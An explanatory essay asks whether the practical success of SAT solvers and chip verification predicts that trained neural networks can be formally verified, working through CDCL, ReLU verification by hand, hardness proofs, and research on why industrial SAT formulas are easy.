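# Does the success of SAT solvers and hardware verification predict that trained neural networks can be verified?

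## The two problems, and the argument from one to the other

Formal verification means proving that a system has a stated property on every possible input, whereas testing covers only some inputs. Chip companies use it on processor designs, and much of that work involves solving the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT), which is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true/false values to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Over the past decade, researchers have built comparable tools for neural networks. A typical task is to prove that no slight change to a particular photograph will alter the label a network gives it.

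Both problems are NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm for either one that avoids exponential running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This has mattered less for SAT than theory suggested, and programs called SAT solvers can settle industrial formulas with a million variables. Some researchers infer that verifying trained networks will become practical in the same way. Others reply that engineers design circuits so that proofs about them succeed, while the optimisation procedure that sets a network's weights usually takes no account of proof. Who is right depends on why SAT solvers succeed and whether the same reason applies to neural networks. Judging that requires a rough understanding of how SAT solvers and network verifiers work.

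### Satisfiability, clauses and resolution

A literal is a variable or its negation, written x or ¬x. A clause is an "or" of literals, such as (x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3), and is true if at least one of its literals is true. Solvers take a formula as an "and" of clauses, so a satisfying assignment must make every clause true.

Translating a circuit into clauses is mechanical. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes (¬c ∨ a), (¬c ∨ b) and (c ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), which together hold exactly when c equals "a and b". To check that a circuit never misbehaves, an engineer adds clauses that hold only when it misbehaves and runs a solver on the formula. A satisfying assignment gives inputs that trigger a bug. If the formula is unsatisfiable, which is the result the engineer hopes for, the circuit is correct.

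A satisfying assignment is easy to check by substituting its values into each clause. Problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that can be checked quickly like this form the class NP. SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it with only a polynomial increase in size. Showing that a formula is unsatisfiable is harder, because with n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to exclude. For a million variables, no computer will ever check more than a tiny fraction of them individually, so a solver has to prove that large groups of assignments fail.

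Today's solvers are based on resolution, a proof system with a single rule, which derives (A ∨ B) from (A ∨ x) and (B ∨ ¬x), where A and B stand for the rest of each clause. If x is false then A must hold, and if x is true then B must. Deriving the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, shows that the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, a formula might have the clauses (x1 ∨ x2), (x1 ∨ ¬x2), (¬x1 ∨ x2) and (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2). The two clauses with x1 resolve to x1, the two with ¬x1 resolve to ¬x1, and those results resolve to the empty clause. This proof takes three steps, while checking every assignment would take four, but on larger formulas the difference can be enormous.

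### Conflict-driven clause learning

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) is the search method of modern SAT solvers. It alternates guesses with forced moves and, after each dead end, adds a clause that keeps the search from running into the same dead end again. Five clauses are enough to see it work:

(¬x1 ∨ x2), (¬x1 ∨ x3), (¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4), (¬x4 ∨ ¬x5), (¬x2 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ x5)

Suppose the solver starts by guessing that x1 is true. Whenever all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining literal must be true. This rule, called unit propagation, now applies four times in a row.

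| Assignment | Why |
|---|---|
| x1 = true | guess |
| x2 = true | (¬x1 ∨ x2) |
| x3 = true | (¬x1 ∨ x3) |
| x4 = true | (¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4) |
| x5 = false | (¬x4 ∨ ¬x5) |

At this point every literal of (¬x2 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ x5) is false, which is a conflict. Plain backtracking would undo the guess and try x1 = false. CDCL first works out what caused the conflict, by resolving the violated clause with the clauses that forced its literals, latest first:

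- resolving with (¬x4 ∨ ¬x5) gives (¬x2 ∨ ¬x4);
- resolving that with (¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4) gives (¬x2 ∨ ¬x3);
- resolving that with (¬x1 ∨ x3) gives (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2);
- resolving that with (¬x1 ∨ x2) gives ¬x1.

The solver adds ¬x1 to the formula as a learned clause and never tries x1 = true again, which disposes of 16 of the 32 assignments. (The formula is satisfiable: setting all five variables to false will do.)

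In this small example, the learned clause achieves no more than backtracking would have, because only one guess led to the conflict. Clause learning helps when there are many guesses. A conflict that appears after the fiftieth guess may depend only on the third and the fiftieth. The learned clause then involves only those two, so the solver can jump back over the irrelevant guesses in between, and the clause rules out the same pair in the rest of the search. Lipton (2009), in *SAT Solvers*, an essay written with much help from the complexity theorist Paul Beame, lists clause learning as one of three keys to fast solvers, along with branching rules guided by the learned clauses and "watched literals", a way of storing the formula that makes unit propagation fast.

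CDCL derives every learned clause by resolution, so a run that ends in "unsatisfiable" yields a resolution proof. CDCL is therefore slow on unsatisfiable formulas that have no short resolution proof, however well it guesses. The textbook example is the pigeonhole formula, which asserts that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. Its shortest resolution proofs grow exponentially with n. The success of solvers in industry therefore has to mean that industrial formulas tend to have short proofs and that solvers tend to find them.

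### Neural networks and their specifications

The networks that verifiers handle best consist of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a constant (a weight), adds up the products and another constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function to the sum z. The most common such function in verified networks is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which equals max(0, z). The neuron is active and outputs z when z is positive; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

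Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, state the verification question in its standard form. An input specification is a set of linear inequalities on the network's inputs, an output specification is a set of linear inequalities on its outputs, and the question is whether any input that meets the input specification produces an output that meets the output specification. To prove a property, one writes its violation as the output specification and shows that no permitted input reaches it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) follow the same convention in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on a yearly contest between verifiers. Each specification describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable, as in circuit verification.

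Researchers most often check local robustness. The input specification is a small box around one example, such as all images whose pixels are each within ε of a given photograph's, and the output specification is that a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one.

### A small network, verified by hand

Take a network with inputs x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and the output

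y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful here, because interval arithmetic allows both neurons to output 2 at once, which would require x2 to be both 1 and −1.

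A better method keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. When z ranges from −2 to 2, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), that is, below z/2 + 1. Together with the two conditions ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, this line encloses the bent graph in a triangle, hence the name triangle relaxation. Adding up the two upper lines gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

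Now x2 cancels, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.5, so a verifier that used only these two techniques would have to return "unknown".

The looseness comes entirely from unstable neurons, which the computed bounds don't show to be always active or always inactive on the inputs considered. Both neurons here are unstable. A stable neuron adds no looseness, because it acts as either the constant 0 or a linear function. Branch and bound therefore splits the problem on an unstable neuron, so that its state is known in each half, and computes the bounds again. Suppose it splits first on the neuron for x1 + x2. The half where that neuron is inactive needs no further work, because y is then a single ReLU with a maximum of 2. In the half where it is active, the triangle relaxation of the other neuron still gives a bound of 3, so the verifier splits again.

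| State of ReLU(x1 + x2) | State of ReLU(x1 − x2) | y equals | y is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | either | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 |
| active | active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |

Every input falls under one of the rows, so y ≤ 2 for all of them and the property holds with a margin. A verifier that keeps splitting until bounds or a counterexample settle every case is complete, meaning it always returns an answer given enough time.

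### How many cases there can be

Suppose a network has u unstable neurons on the given inputs. Choosing a state for each of them makes the network a linear function on a region defined by additional linear inequalities. Checking that region for a counterexample means solving a linear program, which can be done in polynomial time. There are 2ᵘ ways to choose the states, so verification requires solving at most 2ᵘ linear programs. The example had u = 2 and needed three of the four possible cases. Sälzer and Lange conclude that if the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit, verification takes polynomial time, however many inputs and purely linear units the network has.

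Solving all the linear programs is feasible with twenty unstable neurons, which give about a million programs, but not with a hundred, which give about 10³⁰. The 45 networks of the ACAS Xu benchmark, which issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions, have 300 neurons each. If all 300 were unstable, a network would have about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Verifiers still settle many questions about these networks because good bounds settle whole families of patterns at once, just as the first row of the table above covered two patterns.

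The number u depends on the network, the question asked about it, and the method of computing bounds. If x1 in the example ranges only from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.4 to 0.4, both neurons are always active, y equals 2·x1, and one linear program is enough to answer the question. Proofs are therefore easier for small boxes around an input than for large regions. Circuit verification has no obvious counterpart, because a proof that an adder is correct normally covers all of its inputs. Comparing a verifier's success on a large network with a hardware proof therefore requires knowing how large the input region was.

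### Why network verification is NP-complete

In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues reported that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange accepted the result but found gaps in both halves of the proof.

One half of the proof has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues argued that one can guess a bad input, run it through the network and check the output. But the inputs are real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, so the argument needs a guarantee that some bad input is short enough to guess. The original proof gave none. One can repair it by guessing whether each ReLU is on or off and then solving the resulting linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial size, which provides the missing guarantee. The repaired proof also shows that the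 difficulty lies in the neurons' on/off states, which are Boolean, and not in the continuum of inputs, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to reuse SAT technology.

The other half has to show that the problem is as hard as SAT, by turning any SAT formula into a network. The clearest construction uses one hidden layer. Each Boolean variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Each clause becomes one ReLU that outputs 1 when all literals of the clause are false and 0 when the clause holds. For (¬x2 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ x5), from the CDCL example, that unit is

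ReLU(1 − (1 − x2) − (1 − x4) − x5) = ReLU(x2 + x4 − x5 − 1).

It outputs 1 when x2 = x4 = 1 and x5 = 0, and 0 for any other choice of zeros and ones.

Two more ReLUs for each variable rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.4, which don't represent truth values. The sum ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) is the distance of x from ½, and for x between 0 and 1 it reaches ½ only at the two ends. The output y is the total of these distances minus the total of the clause units. With v variables, y can never exceed v/2, and it equals v/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The network can therefore output v/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange show that in the original proof, the unit meant to exclude in-between values accepted every input between 0 and 1, though Katz and colleagues had published their own repair in 2021.

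Edoardo Manino built a competition benchmark on this plan. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the SAT ReLU benchmark encodes each random formula, with v variables and c clauses of three literals, as a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. One output has to reach 1 for the formula to be satisfied, and the other has to stay at or below 0 for the inputs to count as binary. The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables each. Manino built it to catch bugs, since the right answer to each question is known beforehand.

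Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers: zero, one positive and one negative. They conclude that nobody is likely to find a practically interesting class of networks on which verification is always fast. However, this conclusion is about the worst cases within a class. The networks in the proof encode SAT formulas, with weights set by hand rather than learned from data. In the three-literal construction, every clause and variable unit is unstable over the full input box. Whether trained networks resemble these is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address.

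### The argument from SAT

The most careful version of the argument is that NP-completeness alone does not show that network verification is hopeless in practice. SAT is also NP-complete, and solvers still settle most of the formulas that industry gives them.

This argument soundly removes an objection, but it gives no positive reason to expect success, because the same premises hold for problems on which solvers fail. Lipton points out that ciphers such as AES have a very structured hardware circuit, yet by all accounts SAT solvers do not break them. Translating network questions into SAT, which is possible for any problem in NP, does not help either. The translation preserves the answer and keeps the size polynomial, but it may not preserve whatever made the original question easy.

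Clark Barrett, a leading builder of solvers who also worked on Reluplex, gives the strongest statement of the premise about industry. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, he recalls that the field could solve only toy problems twenty years earlier, and says it can now verify whole processor cores and check millions of cloud security policies a day. His account covers both SAT and satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends SAT to formulas about numbers, strings and other data. Edmund Clarke, who won the Turing Award for work on hardware verification, told a 2009 workshop that his community's solvers easily handled all the SAT instances that arise naturally.

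Beame advised treating Clarke's remark cautiously, and Lipton records his reasons. Verification researchers had previously worked on problems in a class thought harder than NP, so SAT felt easy by comparison. Solvers also fail without warning, and in 2009 nobody could explain why. In a later online debate about AI safety, a chip designer said that formal verification typically covers the smaller blocks of a design, while simulation with random and directed tests has to cover the rest. His example was a proof that a double-precision division unit is correct, which took seven and a half hours of computation even after engineers had divided the problem into parts. The precedent is real but narrower than "chips are verified" suggests, because the successes were on components and on formulas that people had worked to make manageable.

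The success of SAT solvers and hardware verification supports a forecast about neural networks only if the reason for that success also applies to networks. People who cite SAT tend to have one of three such reasons in mind, and each can be true or false independently of the others.

### Whether the algorithms carry over

One claim is that the methods themselves transfer, so that something like CDCL can do for networks what CDCL did for circuits. The worked example shows why this is plausible. Let a1 mean "the neuron for x1 + x2 is active" and a2 mean "the neuron for x1 − x2 is active". Each row of the case table rules out one combination of states for a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5, and so gives a clause. The clauses are (a1), (¬a1 ∨ ¬a2) and (¬a1 ∨ a2). The last two resolve to ¬a1, which resolves with a1 to give the empty clause. Branch and bound has in effect produced a resolution proof about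 the states of neurons, using arithmetic to derive the clauses.

Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen built the verifier NeuralSAT on this correspondence. In a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, they say that it follows the design of modern SMT solvers, combining CDCL with a second component that checks whether a given pattern of neuron states is feasible. They add that it runs on a wide range of benchmarks without tuning.

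Barrett's testimony gives grounds for both doubt and optimism. When he and his collaborators first looked at neural networks, "state-of-the-art algorithms were not well suited for the problem". They then adapted an SMT solver to it, and the result scaled orders of magnitude beyond earlier techniques. Some of his Reluplex collaborators concluded that off-the-shelf, general-purpose solvers will not be enough, and that each hard verification task needs a solver designed around knowledge of its domain. Barrett is optimistic because, he writes, solvers have made some of their most exciting progress when their builders developed them alongside a single application, as happened with a solver for text strings that Amazon came to use on its access policies. On that view, network verification is young and most of its gains are still to come.

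That is a good argument for expecting better verifiers, but a weaker one for expecting them to catch up with SAT solvers. A SAT formula comes with its clauses, and checking one takes a few machine instructions, whereas each clause about a network's neuron states must be derived by a bound computation that may pass through every layer. A learned clause also prunes well only if it is short. If a typical dead end depends on the states of several hundred neurons together, the clause that records it will hardly ever apply again, and learning will add computation without saving much search.

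### Whether trained networks have the right structure

A different claim is about the problems rather than the programs. It holds that industrial formulas are easy because they have some structure that solvers exploit, and that trained networks also have exploitable structure. Researchers have proposed several candidates for the structure in industrial formulas, including modular organisation and small treewidth (roughly, the variables connect in a nearly tree-like way).

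For networks, the obvious candidate is neuron stability. If training and small input regions leave most neurons stable, the number u of unstable neurons stays low and the 2ᵘ cases stay manageable. There is evidence that verifiers rely on this. For a benchmark in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrote networks to make stable neurons unstable without changing the functions the networks compute. They report that this makes the same property harder to verify. So the difficulty of a proof depends on how a network represents its function as well as on the function itself, and a network may or may not have the stable neurons that make verification easier.

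The sceptical reply starts from where circuits get their structure. A reader who commented on Lipton's essay traced it to the programmer, who normally has a simple reason in mind why the program is correct. Since people are bad at keeping track of a hundred things at once, that reason probably splits into a small number of cases, and a solver that branches on the right few variables can retrace it. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provable safety for AI, is in the opposite camp but argues along similar lines. He holds that every decently written piece of software comes with an argument in its author's head, and that turning a correct argument into a formal proof should not be difficult. He cites estimates that formal proofs are four to ten times as long as informal ones.

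A trained network has no such author. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network does well on its examples, and nobody has to understand why it does well, let alone be able to explain it in a few cases. A network that has picked up a simple regularity might still have a short proof that it is right. But the best explanation for why programs and circuits have short proofs does not apply to trained networks, and something else would have to take its place. Order alone is not enough, because AES is as orderly as any circuit and solvers still fail on it.

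### Whether networks can be designed for proof

The remaining claim rests on what engineers do, not on networks being verifiable as they come. Lipton credits Suresh Venkatasubramanian with the suggestion that hardware formulas may be easy because designers rework any circuit the solver can't handle until the solver succeeds. In a comment under the essay, Beame added that, in practice, correct systems are commonly easy to verify and buggy ones cause the difficulty, so trouble in verifying a design is itself a sign of a bug. If this explains the success in hardware, the lesson for neural networks is to build and train them with proof in mind.

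Omohundro defended this position in replies to Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which doubts whether proofs can protect against the main dangers of AI. He answers the common objection that no method can verify software in general by saying that nobody needs to, because "we are *designing* our systems so that they can be verified". He says designers should put a time limit on any part of a system whose behaviour is hard to predict, such as a SAT search, and add a fail-safe path. If they cannot put provable bounds on the safety of the whole system, he argues, they should not expose the public to it. Some of the Reluplex researchers had a milder version of the idea for neural networks themselves. Engineers already prune networks and reduce the precision of their weights to save memory and energy, and the same steps may make the networks easier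 to verify.

The chip designer who commented on Dickson's essay wrote that hardware engineers have every incentive to make designs easy to test and debug, and work with clean ones and zeros, yet formal verification covers only small parts of their designs. Omohundro did not dispute this limit. He called the technique behind the division proof a kind of brute force that he did not expect to extend smoothly to a whole system, and he put his hope in AI systems that can write higher-level mathematical proofs. He was not troubled by the seven and a half hours, because a proof remains valid however long it took to find.

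Faster solvers would not answer Dickson's own objection, which is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the dangers people care about are in the physical world. When engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified the landing software of the Perseverance rover, they showed that bugs in the code would not make it fail, but not that the rover would land. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in such missions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about proposals to verify an AI system against a formal model of the world. Someone then has to show that the model is accurate, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit".

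Circuits and networks also differ in how completely we can specify what they should do, which a comparison of running times doesn't show. A divider circuit should divide, and a proof that it does so correctly covers nearly everything anyone wants to know about its logic. Networks are useful precisely where no such specification exists. Sälzer and Lange give the example of an X-ray classifier, where linear inequalities on pixels cannot express "the picture shows a bone with a hairline fracture". Local robustness is used as a substitute, and it is worth having for its own sake but is much weaker than correctness. Verifying networks could therefore become as routine as verifying circuits and still tell us less about whether they work correctly.

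Not all advocates of design for proof extend the claim to neural networks. In reply to a talk arguing that the weights of complex networks are intractable, Omohundro pointed to work that proves properties of simpler networks, but agreed that "this approach isn't likely to be practical" for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. For these he proposes a gatekeeper, a small program that stands between the AI system and the world. The system must supply a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof passes its check. This design can use the chip industry's method in full because it leaves the network itself unverified.

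## Industrial SAT formulas: why solvers succeed on them

Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about why solvers do so well on industrial formulas, which come from applications such as chip verification. Over a wide range of clause-to-variable ratios, unsatisfiable random formulas almost always need resolution proofs of exponential length, so CDCL is slow on them. Solvers fail on random formulas far smaller than the industrial ones they solve every day. Their success therefore can't be explained by SAT being easy on average and hard only in rare, contrived cases, and industrial formulas must have some property that random ones lack.

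Short proofs alone would not explain the solvers' success either. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2020 that finding a short resolution proof is NP-hard even when one exists. To be useful for neural networks, an explanation also has to involve a property that one can look for in a network.

### Narrow formulas

An early explanation was that industrial formulas are long and thin. Researchers measure this by drawing a formula as a graph, with a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. (Some instead use the incidence graph, which has a node for each variable and each clause, and an edge between each clause and every variable in it.) When the nodes are placed in a row, some number of edges passes over each gap between neighbours. The cutwidth is the smallest that the largest of these numbers can be, over all orderings of the nodes. If it is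 small, a solver that works through the variables in the best order has to store little about the ones it has already processed.

In 2001 Mukul Prasad, Philip Chong and Kurt Keutzer asked why engineers can efficiently generate tests for manufacturing faults in practical chips, a task that amounts to solving SAT formulas. Their main result, as reported in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026), is that a search that stores its intermediate results and assigns the variables in a fixed order takes time O(n·2²ᶠʷ), where n is the number of variables, w is the cutwidth and f is the largest number of gates that any one gate feeds. This is polynomial if f stays fixed and w grows only logarithmically with n. But the bound rises steeply with f and w, and the second factor is already about 10¹² when f = 2 and w = 10.

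Treewidth and pathwidth are more common measures of the same kind. The definition of pathwidth uses a sequence of sets of the graph's nodes, called bags. Every node must be in some bag, the two ends of every edge must be together in some bag, and the bags that contain any given node must be consecutive. The pathwidth is the smallest possible size of the largest bag, minus one. Treewidth has the same definition except that the bags form a tree instead of a sequence, and the bags that contain any given node must be connected in that tree. A sequence is one kind of tree, so the treewidth is never larger than the pathwidth. A tree has treewidth 1.

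Small treewidth makes SAT easy because an algorithm can go through the bags in order and record, for each one, which true/false combinations are compatible with the clauses so far. A bag of w + 1 variables has at most 2ʷ⁺¹ combinations, however many variables the whole formula has. For any fixed limit on the treewidth, SAT therefore takes linear time.

But most industrial formulas are not narrow. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) reports upper bounds on treewidth for about 7,000 formulas. For those from the application tracks of the yearly SAT competitions, the bound averaged 32% of the number of variables. At that ratio, a formula with 10,000 variables has a bound of 3,200, and a table with 2³²⁰⁰ entries is too large to store. The true widths may be lower, since the bounds came from a heuristic, but they would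 have to be about a hundred times lower for the table to be small enough. CDCL also doesn't build such tables, so the speed of a different algorithm on narrow formulas doesn't explain why CDCL is fast.

### Backdoors

Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed a different explanation in 2003, that a large formula may contain a few variables that control all the rest. *Recursive Backdoors for SAT* (Mählmann, Siebertz and Vigny, 2021) gives the standard definitions. They depend on a chosen class of easy formulas, such as those whose clauses have at most two literals. A set of variables is a strong backdoor if every assignment to them leaves an easy formula. Given a strong backdoor of size k, one can settle the original formula by solving 2ᵏ easy ones. A set is a weak backdoor if at least one assignment leaves an easy, satisfiable formula, so only satisfiable formulas have weak backdoors.

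Weak backdoors in industrial formulas contain a small share of the variables, but this is limited evidence that they explain why solvers succeed. Zulkoski and colleagues cite earlier work that often found shares of around 1% in industrial formulas, and their own averages were 3% for application formulas and 11% for random ones. In a formula with a million variables, 1% is still 10,000, far too many to try every combination of values. More importantly, when an engineer verifies a correct design, the formula is unsatisfiable and so has no weak backdoors.

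Strong backdoors would be the relevant ones, but Zulkoski and colleagues thought it infeasible to compute any useful bound on their size. Later theory partly explains why. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a strong backdoor of size k to formulas whose incidence graph has no cycles. Its running time is linear in the size of the formula but doubly exponential in k, and the paper proves that a much better dependence on k would yield a faster SAT algorithm than any now known. For easy classes with treewidth 2 or more, the paper shows that the exponential part of the running time probably cannot depend on k alone. If solvers benefit from strong backdoors, their branching heuristics must find them without an explicit search.

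A learned clause can carry information from one assignment of the backdoor variables to the next, so Zulkoski and colleagues defined a version of backdoors for CDCL solvers. Under their definition, a set of variables is a backdoor if CDCL can settle the formula while guessing values only for variables in that set, with learning and restarts allowed. (A restart abandons the current guesses but keeps the learned clauses.) They proved that some formulas with N variables have a backdoor of about log N variables when restarts are allowed, while a solver that learns but never restarts, and that undoes its guesses one at a time, needs a backdoor whose size is proportional to N.

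They also tested three restart policies on 2,145 formulas from SAGE, a program that searches software for bugs.

| Restart policy | Backdoor, share of variables | Average conflicts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| after every conflict | 13% | 50,470 | 6.1 s |
| standard schedule | 16% | 133,246 | 8.6 s |
| never | 25% | 256,046 | 18.1 s |

Runs with smaller backdoors were faster, but it is unclear whether the smaller backdoors caused the speed. Zulkoski and colleagues identified each backdoor after the run finished, by collecting the variables in the learned clauses that the result depended on. A run that needed fewer learned clauses for any reason would therefore tend to have a smaller backdoor. Backdoor size also seems to depend partly on the solver, since it differed across the three rows even though the formulas were the same.

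### Communities

A third candidate is modular organisation. A formula has community structure if its variables fall into groups such that most clauses stay within one group. The usual measure is modularity, written Q. For a given division into communities, it is

Q = the sum over all communities of (e − d²),

where e is the share of all edge weight that lies inside the community and d is the share of all edge ends that belong to its nodes. The subtracted term is what one would expect if the edges were random. The modularity of a graph is the highest Q that any division achieves. Two separate, identical clusters give 2·(1/2 − 1/4) = 0.5, and c of them give 1 − 1/c.

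Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues (2016), in *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances*, found that most application formulas have high modularity while random formulas have very low modularity. Zulkoski and colleagues later measured averages of 0.75 for application formulas and 0.14 for random ones. For comparison, networks in other fields with strong communities usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Zack Newsham and colleagues had also found a moderate correlation between modularity and running time. But Ansótegui and colleagues found that learned clauses usually contain variables from different communities, so a solver tends to destroy the original division as it works. This fits badly with the most appealing of the proposed explanations for solvers' success, in which the solver deals with one community at a time.

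Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, proved that high modularity does not guarantee that a formula is easy to solve. They start with any formula, however hard, and add a new variable x and the clause (x ∨ y ∨ z) for every pair of old variables y and z. Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so the new formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, but every variable now shares a clause with every other. They then make 100 copies with separate variables. The graph of the combined formula has 100 separate clusters and modularity of at least 0.99, and solving this formula is as hard as solving the original. SAT therefore remains NP-hard on formulas with modularity arbitrarily close to 1.

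This construction is artificial, so Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas that others had designed to resemble industrial ones. The generator divides n variables into c communities. Each clause draws its variables from a single community with probability p, and otherwise draws each from a different community. The expected modularity is at least p − 1/c. They proved that if c grows more slowly than n^(1/10) and the number of clauses grows in proportion to n, unsatisfiable formulas of this type almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs, so CDCL takes exponential time on them.

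The restriction on communities is severe, since n^(1/10) is only about four for a million variables. Mull and colleagues also ran the solver MiniSat on formulas with more communities, using p = 0.9. Running time still grew exponentially, but it depended much more on the size of a community than on the size of the formula. With communities of about 270 variables, formulas of 165,000 variables took only about three times as long as formulas of 3,000. Communities may therefore help a lot without removing the exponential growth. Mull and colleagues note that lowering the time from 2^(n^(1/2)) to 2^(n^(1/4)) could decide whether a formula is solvable in practice. For 10,000 variables, this would reduce the number of steps from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰.

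### How well the measures predict running time

If one of these properties were the main reason for solvers' success, it should at least predict which formulas take longer. Zulkoski and colleagues tested this by using regressions to predict the logarithm of the running time of MapleCOMSPS, which won the main track of the 2016 SAT competition. The table gives the adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in running time that the regression explains. Every row except the last includes the numbers of variables and clauses.

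| Measures used | Application formulas | Hand-crafted formulas | SAGE formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| size only | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| size and treewidth | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| size and communities | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| size and backdoors (with learning and restarts) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| best combination of five measures | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

For application formulas, size predicts almost nothing, and adding treewidth and communities barely improves the prediction. Even the best combination of measures leaves 71% of the variation unexplained. The rows are not strictly comparable, because some measures required too much computation to obtain for every formula. The backdoor figure for application formulas, for example, covers only 420 of 1,238. Newsham and colleagues found a stronger relationship for communities, but they pooled all types of formula and did not simplify the formulas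 first.

The figures for SAGE are high because all of those formulas came from one program, and their size alone already predicted most of the running time. A measure that works well within one family of problems can fail across families. In network verification, too, a measure that ranks questions about one set of aircraft controllers by difficulty may be useless for image classifiers.

### Proofs built chunk by chunk

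The measures so far describe the structure of a formula, while Singh and colleagues look at the structure of its proof. They observe that CDCL often works through a formula locally, settling one part and carrying forward only a short summary. They call a division of the formula into such parts, together with the summaries, a proofdoor.

The summaries are interpolants. Suppose an unsatisfiable formula splits into two parts, A and B. An interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and contains only variables that occur in both. For example, let A be (a) and (¬a ∨ b), and let B be (¬b ∨ c) and (¬c). The only shared variable is b, and b is an interpolant because it follows from A and contradicts B. Once a solver has derived b, it can complete the proof without using a again.

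A proofdoor extends this to a chain. It divides the clauses into chunks A₁ to Aₖ and places an interpolant at each cut. The first interpolant follows from A₁. Each later one follows from the interpolant before it together with the chunk in between, and the last one contradicts Aₖ. The size of the resulting proof depends on five numbers:

| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of variables in the formula |
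| k | number of chunks |
| c | largest number of clauses in any interpolant |
| w | largest pathwidth of any chunk, measured on its incidence graph |
| s | largest number of clauses from one interpolant that a single clause of the next one depends on |

(The last interpolant may also have at most s clauses.) Singh and colleagues prove that such a formula has a resolution proof of size O(n·3ʷ⁺ˢ·k·c).

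1. Take one clause C of some interpolant and assume that it is false. The chunk before it and at most s clauses of the previous interpolant then contradict each other.
2. The chunk has a sequence of bags of width w. Adding the s clauses to every bag raises the width to at most w + s.
3. By an earlier theorem, an unsatisfiable formula of pathwidth p has a resolution proof of size O(n·3ᵖ). The contradiction therefore has a proof of size O(n·3ʷ⁺ˢ).
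4. Removing the assumption that C is false turns this proof into a derivation of C.
5. Each interpolant has at most c clauses and there are k chunks, which gives the remaining two factors.

Singh and colleagues call a proofdoor small if c and k grow at most in proportion to n, and w and s at most in proportion to log n. The bound is then polynomial, because 3 to the power log n is a power of n. The bound doesn't depend on the pathwidth of the whole formula, so a very wide formula can still have a short proof, provided that each chunk is narrow and little information has to pass between chunks.

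Their main example is proving that floating-point addition always gives the same result for a + b and b + a. The formula describes a miter, a circuit that feeds two circuits the same inputs and outputs 1 exactly when their outputs differ. Here the two circuits are copies of one adder, with the inputs swapped. The adder compares the exponents, shifts the smaller number to align it with the larger, adds, normalises the sum and rounds it. Singh and colleagues cut both copies at the same places, down to single bits where the circuit does arithmetic. Almost all the interpolant clauses they need express equality between a wire in the left copy and its counterpart in the right copy. For instance, if two operand bits and the incoming carry agree in both copies, the sum bit and the outgoing carry must agree too. Each new equality depends on a constant number of earlier ones, so s and w stay constant,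 while c and k grow only with the number of bits. The formula as a whole has large pathwidth.

This is the first explanation in this line of work that covers a realistic type of hardware formula and comes with a proof. The circuit is simplified, however, and handles only positive numbers in normal form, not infinities or other special values. The framework also covers Paul Beame and Vincent Liew's 2019 proof that integer multiplication gives the same result in either order.

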